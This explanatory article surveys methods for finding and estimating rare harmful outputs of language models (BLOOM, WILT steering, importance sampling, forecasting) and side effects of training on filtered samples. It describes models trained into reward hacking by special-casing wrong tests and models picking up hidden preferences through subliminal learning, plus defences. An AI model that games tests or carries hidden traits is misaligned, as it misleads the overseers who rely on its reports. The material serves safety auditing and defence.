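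Such rare behaviour can still be worth finding. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model answering a million queries a day would produce a one-in-a-million output about once a day. If 10,000 samples contain no example of the behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

### How BLOOM-WILT gets more examples from fewer samples

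BLOOM, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, needs only a short description of the behaviour. An auditor model then works through four stages:

1. It reasons about what the behaviour is and why it matters.
2. It invents varied scenarios in which a chatbot might show the behaviour.
3. It plays the user in each scenario and records the conversation with the audited model.
4. It scores each conversation from 0 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

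BLOOM doesn't adapt its scenarios or messages to the model it is testing. The only way to get a higher score from a scenario is to run it several times and keep the highest-scoring conversation (best-of-n).

Skapars and Manino leave the other stages alone and change the third in two ways. First, the auditor model reads its recent conversations and their scores after each round, then writes a new strategy and a new opening message. Second, their program steers the audited model's replies. At every token, it runs the model once as normal and once with added instructions to show the behaviour, then samples from

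softmax(log p(v) + β log p_b(v))

where p(v) is the model's normal probability for the token v, p_b(v) is its probability with the added instructions, and β sets the strength. The softmax turns the sums back into probabilities, so each token's chance is proportional to p(v) · p_b(v)^β. A token therefore needs a reasonable probability in both runs to be a likely choice.

One tested behaviour was bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, a harmless quirk ChatGPT once had. Suppose the next word in a reply about cooking is "chefs" with probability 99% or "goblins" with probability 1%, and that the added instructions change these to 10% and 90%. The chance of "goblins" is then 8% at β = 1, 45% at β = 2 and 88% at β = 3.

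The method resembles DExperts, but both sets of probabilities come from the audited model, so there is no second model to train. The method also excludes any token whose probability under the normal model is below one in 10,000.

#### The comparison at equal computation

The earlier comparison of best-of-n, token-level searches and steering used 100 scenarios in which Qwen3.5-4B might encourage self-harm. The table adds the revised strategies and the scores that a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same conversations.

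| Method | Average score | Second judge | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 51.0% | 44.3% | 27.5% |
| Revised strategies | 66.2% | 55.4% | 27.6% |
| Steered replies | 99.5% | 96.0% | 37.1% |
| Both (WILT) | 100.0% | 94.1% | 40.0% |

Steering is far ahead with either judge. The second judge's lower scores may partly reflect the winner's curse, since the first judge helped choose which conversations to keep. This would explain why the averages hardly changed for two token-level searches that didn't use the judge's score to choose between conversations. But the second judge may also be stricter about conversations in which the behaviour is strong.

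In a separate test, where the model replied just once to each message, Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary replies best-of-n needed to match the average score of a single steered reply. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5; the highest was for self-harm encouragement by Qwen3.5-4B. Ordinary sampling matched the steered average in all six, so the normal model can reach that level of bad behaviour without steering.

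### Why a high score doesn't mean a common behaviour

BLOOM's percentages measure how strongly a behaviour appears in a conversation, not how often it occurs. A conversation without the behaviour typically gets 10%. An average of 55% could therefore come from a model that partly shows the behaviour in every conversation, or from one that shows it fully in half and not at all in the rest.

The test with single replies confirms that scores predict frequency poorly. For political bias, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B had almost the same average scores without steering, 28% and 27%, but matching a steered reply took 63 ordinary samples from Qwen and 491 from Gemma.

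The share of kept conversations that show the behaviour overstates how often it occurs. If the behaviour occurs in 8% of ordinary conversations and the auditor keeps the highest-scoring of every eight, it will appear in 49% of the kept ones. Steering distorts the sample further because it favours some bad replies over others. Skapars and Manino found that steering did not produce the high-scoring replies that ordinary sampling did, and did not make those replies any more likely than other ordinary replies.

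With plain collecting, an auditor who records the total number of draws can calculate how often the judge flags an output, but that rate applies only to the prompts tested. The 3.7% in the 2022 study is the rate for a chatbot answering questions from a particular list, and BLOOM generates its scenarios to bring out the behaviour.

#### Rankings that change with the method

WILT scored higher than best-of-n in 30 of 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours, and it changed which models looked safest. With best-of-n, Qwen3.5-4B scored more than 30 points lower than Llama-3.2-3B on reinforcing delusions, encouraging self-harm and giving dangerous medical advice. With WILT, both models scored at least 99.9% on delusions and self-harm, and Qwen scored 11 points higher than Llama on medical advice.

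Skapars and Manino assume that WILT's ranking is closer to the models' true worst-case behaviour, because WILT finds more examples. That is reasonable for judging what a model can be led to say, but it doesn't show that Qwen and Llama are equally risky in everyday use, where nobody steers their replies.

The ranking may also partly reflect how easy each model is to steer. Gemma-4-E4B looked safest on several behaviours, but it scored only 12% on talking about goblins, compared with at least 85% for the other three models. Talking about goblins is harmless, so safety training probably doesn't explain the low score. Skapars and Manino suggest that Gemma may be harder to steer, in which case its low scores on other behaviours are weaker evidence of safety.

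#### Why likely tokens don't make a reply realistic

To check that steered replies were realistic, Skapars and Manino measured how probable each token was under the normal model. By this measure, steered replies looked more natural than ordinary ones, with an average of 37.1% per token compared with 27.5%. (These are geometric means, which give more weight to unlikely tokens than ordinary averages do.)

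One reason is that adding the two sets of log-probabilities favours tokens that were already likely. Suppose the added instructions make no difference at some point in the reply, and the model gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%. With β = 1.5, the first token's probability still rises to 89%. The steered text is then more predictable than the model's normal output, which raises its score without making it more realistic.

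An average can also hide the token that matters most. Suppose a 250-token reply averages 37% per token, and one token is replaced with another that has a probability of one in 10,000, which might be the word that turns a refusal into an agreement. If the other probabilities stay the same, the reply becomes 3,700 times less likely, but its average only falls to 36%. Skapars and Manino also report the least likely token, which helps but doesn't show whether the reply contains other unlikely tokens.

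Repetition is another problem, because a model often assigns text a higher probability after generating it once. The measure also leaves out the user's messages. Two of the search methods wrote repetitive, ungrammatical messages to the model, and its replies still had ordinary token probabilities.

### Correcting for an unsafe model

Importance sampling can turn examples from a steered model into an estimate of how often the normal model misbehaves. The auditor samples from the steered model, called the proposal, and gives each output a weight that corrects for how much more or less likely the steering made it.

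Let p(o|x) be the normal model's probability for an output o, g(o|x) the proposal's, and h(x, o) a judge's verdict, 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. The probability of a harmful output is the sum of p(o|x) · h(x, o) over all outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(o|x) doesn't change the sum, but turns it into an average over samples from the proposal. With k such samples, the estimate is

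(1/k) · Σ w(oᵢ) · h(x, oᵢ), where w(o) = p(o|x)/g(o|x)

Suppose the normal model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and the proposal does so half the time without changing the relative probabilities of the harmful replies. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 500 samples from the proposal, about 250 are harmful, so their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. If the 500 samples came from the normal model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

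The estimate depends heavily on the proposal. Suppose half of the harmful probability belongs to politely worded replies, which the proposal produces only once in 100,000 tries. A run of 500 samples will almost always contain none of them, so its estimate will be half the true probability. About once in 200 runs, a polite reply will appear with a weight of 5 and make the estimate 100 times too high. The average over many runs is still right, but an auditor who does only one run will probably get an estimate that is too low.

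The ideal proposal is the distribution that collecting would give, which contains only harmful outputs and preserves their relative probabilities. Every weight would then equal Z, the acceptance rate, so one sample would be enough to find Z. But the auditor would already need to know Z to calculate that weight, and drawing the sample by rejection would take 1/Z tries on average.

Angell and colleagues approximate the ideal by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They keep the proposal close to the normal model by mixing the steered model's token probabilities with the normal model's, and by switching back to the normal model after a set number of tokens. The probabilities of tokens after the switch cancel out in w, so only the tokens before it affect the weight. They use a tenth of the test queries to choose how strongly to steer, how much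 to mix and when to switch.

WILT's samples would not give a correct estimate this way, because its rule against unlikely tokens makes some outputs impossible. If such tokens make up 1% of the probability at each step, 92% of ordinary 250-token replies contain at least one. The estimate would miss any harmful replies among them.

#### What the estimates show

Angell and colleagues first measured how much a normal test misses. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around safety training. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful answer when the model gave one greedy answer, and the share that led to at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

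| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these hits may be false. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one false hit in 10,000 samples. For Olmo, only 17.9% of requests had any hit in that many samples, so if false hits are spread evenly over the requests, the judge's actual rate of false hits on Olmo's answers must be lower than one in 10,000.

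Importance sampling gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so this comparison doesn't cover the rarest cases. For one request to Phi-4, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, which is far too small to check by ordinary sampling.

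The estimates also depended heavily on how a request was worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore of little use for predicting how the model will respond when another user words the same request differently.

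### From tested prompts to untested ones

In their 2025 work on forecasting, Jones and colleagues address this by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a test. They convert each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, P, to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln P)

which rises with P. The theory of extreme values suggests that the highest scores should increase in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts they expect after release.

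Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. If the straight line holds, each tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of 10^(−1.5), or about 3%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of 10^(−0.75), or about 18%. A developer could therefore expect a serious problem even though no prompt in the test had a probability above one in 1,000.

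In the main misuse test, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

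Most of these forecasts used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more full answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would exceed 50%. They suggested that importance sampling could make this kind of test practical, and Angell and colleagues later showed that it could.

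Angell and colleagues tested their own forecast on the paraphrases. If a share F of tested prompts have a risk of at most τ, the chance that n new prompts include at least one above τ is 1 − Fⁿ. If one prompt in 1,000 is above τ, 5,000 new prompts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one. Estimates from 30% of the paraphrases gave accurate forecasts for the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of nearly every request in both groups.

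Both methods assume that users will send the kinds of prompts the auditor tested, but people trying to cause harm will change their prompts when the first ones fail.

### When no example turns up

Importance sampling needs at least one example of the behaviour, so it can fail for the same reason as a search with ARCA. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) illustrates this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ because the outputs behave like random numbers.

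They therefore compared importance sampling with methods that need no example. Each method had to estimate how often random prompts would make a very small language model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, which they measured with over four billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

The best method that needs no examples of the rare behaviour splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other run. This turns 65,000 real runs into more than four billion artificial ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, probably because the two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent.

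Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu instead reach the rare event by discarding samples in stages:

1. Draw many activations from a distribution fitted to the model's normal ones.
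2. Discard those that are furthest from producing the token.
3. Replace them with slightly altered copies of the survivors.
4. Repeat with a stricter threshold until the survivors produce the token.

The estimated probability is the product of the fractions of samples that survive each stage. Six stages that each keep a tenth are enough for a one-in-a-million event. But the surviving samples are activations rather than texts, so the auditor gets a probability without a prompt to read or an example to train on.

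When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method was more accurate than combining activation parts on two of the three small models and about as accurate on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest that auditors may prefer the older method when looking for catastrophic failures and the new one when they have to limit false alarms.

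## Training on samples that passed a filter

A developer can collect a model's best outputs, rather than the worst ones an auditor would read, and train a model on them so that it later produces good outputs without a filter. But the model also learns from features of the accepted samples that the score doesn't measure.

The usual procedure is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Lambert sets out in four steps:

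1. Choose a set of prompts and a reward model.
2. Sample several outputs for each prompt from the current model.
3. Score the outputs and keep the best.
4. Train the model on those outputs, as if people had written them as model answers.

If the model trained on its own outputs without the filter in step 3, it would stay the same on average, so any average change comes from the filter. This method uses the score only to choose the training data, rather than training the generator directly against the filter.

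A developer can keep the best outputs for each prompt or the best overall, and the choice affects which prompts the model trains on. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four outputs for each. Keeping the best output for each prompt gives one training example per prompt. Keeping the five best outputs overall gives two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best output scores only 0.6, so the model isn't trained on the prompt it handles worst.

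### Teaching a model to disagree with its user

Language models take the user's side in personal conflicts more often than people do, a fault called social sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng et al., 2026) reduced it by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own filtered responses. For each conflict, a frozen copy of the model named three people besides the user whom the advice would affect. The model wrote ten responses, and the frozen copy then played the user and each of the other three people. Any of the four could veto a response.

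The training makes responses that everyone accepted more likely relative to those that someone vetoed. A second term, with weight α, trains the model on the accepted responses, as rejection-sampling fine-tuning does. Most of the training's effect came from this second term. On a set of advice questions, the trained model endorsed the user's behaviour 80.2% of the time without the term and 57.3% of the time with α = 0.5, compared with 52.7% for people.

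These are the endorsement rates on new prompts:

| Prompts | Before training | After training | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 82.6% | 48.9% | 49.6% (people's answers) |
| Statements of intent to cause harm | 52.3% | 2.8% | 0% |

The rates include only responses that clearly endorse or criticise what the user did. For general advice, 115 of 1,000 responses did so before training and 282 did after, so the first row describes a minority of the answers.

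The model can also become too critical. When forum users asked whether they were at fault in a conflict, the trained model more often blamed people whom other readers had cleared. On general advice, the endorsement rate fell with each round of training, from 83.4% after the first to 45.0% after the third. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that more rounds would lower it further, which would be over-optimisation.

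### How hard prompts drop out

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used ordinary rejection when they tested the models. A judge checked whether each response engaged with the user's question at all. If a response didn't, they drew another, and after five failures they dropped the prompt. Responses from several methods that relied only on special instructions, such as "Be critical", often failed this check. Dropping a prompt means a method isn't penalized for being unable to answer it, and different methods may be scored on different prompts.

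The same rule would do more damage in a training set. Suppose the prompts are split equally into easy, moderate and hard ones, whose responses pass the filter 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Within five tries, nearly all the easy prompts, 97% of the moderate ones and 41% of the hard ones produce an accepted response. Hard prompts then make up 17% of the training set instead of 33%. If the developer draws five responses to every prompt and keeps all those that pass, their share falls to 7%.

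The examples that remain for hard prompts are also the least reliable. If only 5% of the responses to a prompt are good, and the filter accepts all of those plus 5% of the bad ones, about half of the accepted responses are bad. For a prompt where 90% are good, fewer than 1% of the accepted responses are bad.

The sycophancy training could lose prompts in a similar way, because the model learns nothing from a conflict if the simulated people veto all ten responses. In the first round, they vetoed about 84% of the responses that clearly sided with the user, and about the same share of those that clearly challenged the user. If each response independently had a 16% chance of passing, about 17% of prompts would have no accepted response. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the same procedure with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated people vetoed every response. The procedure worked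 only after an AI coding tool had adjusted the instructions and settings.

To get more acceptable responses, the procedure also asks the model to write some of the ten from the viewpoint of another person in the conflict. This is probably why the trained model sometimes replied as if it were that person, for example by describing how its feelings were hurt. It did this in 26.7% of its responses to statements of harmful intent. The simulated people had judged whether a response supported or challenged the user, not who seemed to be speaking. Another round of training, which favoured responses in an assistant's voice, reduced the rate to 4.9%.

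### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

Other side effects are harder to notice than a wrong voice. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program can pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case, and they called such a program a hack.

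They created the training data in three steps:

1. Sample solutions with a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. With this prompt, 28% of solutions were hacks.
2. Draw ten solutions to each problem, select ones that are not hacks, and discard any hacks that remain.
3. Train GPT-4o-mini on the selected solutions with the system prompt removed.

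The data contained only 146 solutions, and the researchers inspected many of them by hand. They found and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. This mattered because those hacks would have made up 1% to 2% of the data, and *Countdown-Code* reports that models can learn to cheat when as few as 1% of the fine-tuning examples contain cheating.

Even so, the trained model produced hacks significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training data, training on the filtered solutions made hacks rarer.

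They attribute this to the filter judging only the final program, while the training data also included the reasoning the model wrote before it. The model mentioned the test cases in 50% of the 146 pieces of reasoning, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one piece, it noticed that a test gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0, considered adding a special case, then wrote a correct program. Training with the system prompt removed teaches the model to think about special cases without being told to, which can lead to a hack on a new problem.

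Training on the same solutions also increased hacking in GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, it reduced hacking, but by less than when the system prompt was left in. Since the effect of removing the prompt carried over to other models, some of it probably comes from the content of the reasoning. The researchers did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have tested this directly. They found the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think it explains why today's leading models hack.

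The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the solutions. The researchers suspect the model may also have learned from patterns that no reader would notice.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues had reported such an effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, for example with a system prompt saying it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then trained a "student", the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining answers. After this training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

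In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had. They used 10,000 filtered lists per training set and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Students trained on lists from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when training and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt, and in up to 97.9% when both used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

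The effect was also sensitive to the training method and the system prompt. Both studies trained their open models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. With the default system prompt, wolves appeared in 1.0% of answers when the addition's size, called its rank, was 2, in 50.4% at rank 32 and in 22.0% at rank 256. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also largely disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training. At rank 32, removing the default prompt for the test reduced the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%.

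They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on a behaviour. This is only partly reassuring, because LoRA is common (the sycophancy study used it too) and a developer may well use the same system prompt for training and deployment. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method isn't public.

A teacher's preference can pass to a student through paraphrased text as well as number lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on a teacher's paraphrases, after strict checks that each one kept the original meaning. It reports that the students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

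#### Why the starting model matters

So far, studies have shown reliable transfer only when the teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that one small enough training step on any teacher output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

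A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and let J describe how the model's output for some prompt changes as its weights change. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The part of this step that points in the direction of the teacher's change is proportional to

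Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative, whatever the prompt is about. If the student had started from a different model, its J would differ from the teacher's. The result would no longer be a square and could be negative.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the experiments with system prompts, because there the teacher and student have the same weights. But it shows why filtering by subject does so little, since a prompt about numbers can move the student towards the teacher just as a prompt about animals can.

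Rejection-sampling fine-tuning normally meets the condition of a shared starting model, because the model trains on its own outputs. Training on these outputs is harmless if they come from the same model with the same prompt, because they then carry no hidden preference that the model doesn't already have. The risk comes from outputs sampled with different instructions, or from a version of the model that has since had other training.

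### Why scoring each output isn't enough

Rejecting some outputs leaves the relative probabilities of the accepted ones unchanged. This is an advantage when screening an ordinary model, but when the accepted outputs are used as training data, they also keep any fault in those relative probabilities.

Suppose a neutral model starts 2% of its lists with a 7, and a cat-loving teacher starts 3% that way. In 10,000 lists, about 300 of the teacher's would start with a 7, compared with about 200 of the neutral model's. None of the 300 is wrong, so scoring each list separately gives a filter no reason to reject any of them. Comparing the teacher's whole set with 10,000 lists from the neutral model would easily reveal the difference, because chance alone would rarely change the count by more than about 30.

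The developer could correct the data by randomly discarding a third of the lists that start with a 7. But this requires knowing how often the neutral model writes such lists, and a developer who has the neutral model could sample from it instead.

For the coding problems, the filter could have scored the reasoning as well as the program. When a commenter suggested this, one of the researchers predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. If that is right, a better filter would help, but much of the effect in GPT-4o-mini would remain.

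### Reducing what the student picks up

The easiest remedy is to keep the prompt that produced the samples in the training data, as in the version of the coding experiment where hacks became rarer. Researchers also use this method, called inoculation prompting, against subliminal learning. It works only if the developer knows which prompt caused the fault.

A penalty on KL divergence doesn't require that knowledge. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, minimise

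ordinary training loss + λ · KL(p₀‖p)

where p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. They set λ to 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then lower it steadily to zero. The student therefore stays close to the original model early on and has more freedom later. They call this liminal training.

They tested it on number lists and on solutions to school maths problems, both written by teachers with a favourite animal. For the maths data, they removed solutions with wrong answers and any that mentioned the animal. The table shows average changes across five small models, in percentage points:

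| | Ordinary training | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of naming the animal, number lists | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Probability of naming the animal, maths solutions | +3.32 | +0.85 |
| Accuracy on maths problems | +23.0 | +22.2 |

Some results were weaker than the averages. With the maths data, the probability still rose by 4.14 points for Gemma-3-4B, and Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less in accuracy than it did with ordinary training. Rewording the prompts often failed to stop the transfer, and freezing some of the model's layers stopped only part of it and reduced what the model learned about maths. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well than applying it early.

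A developer who knows which fault to look for can use a narrower restriction. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limit how far the student can move in a direction associated with the unwanted trait. This reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% and slightly lowered accuracy on the main task.

Egan and colleagues look for a trait that nobody has identified. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher write datasets for several different tasks, then trains a separate copy of the original model on each. The skills learned should vary from task to task, but a hidden trait should change every copy's weights in much the same way. STIFLE averages the weight changes and divides the average by how much they vary, which emphasizes the changes that are consistent across copies.

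Suppose the trait changes the weights by an average of 1 unit with a variance of 0.01, and a skill changes them by an average of 10 units with a variance of 25. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.4 for the skill, even though the skill's average change is ten times as large.

The developer can then exaggerate the change to see what it does. In the experiments, the model started mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated conversations. Removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. But STIFLE always finds some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The method also needs several training runs, and the tests covered only animal preferences.

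A developer can also test the teacher before using its outputs, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests. Testing the student is still worthwhile, and the test should cover more than the teacher's known traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students sometimes pick up a related preference, such as a different favourite colour, instead of the teacher's own. A test for the teacher's preference would miss this.
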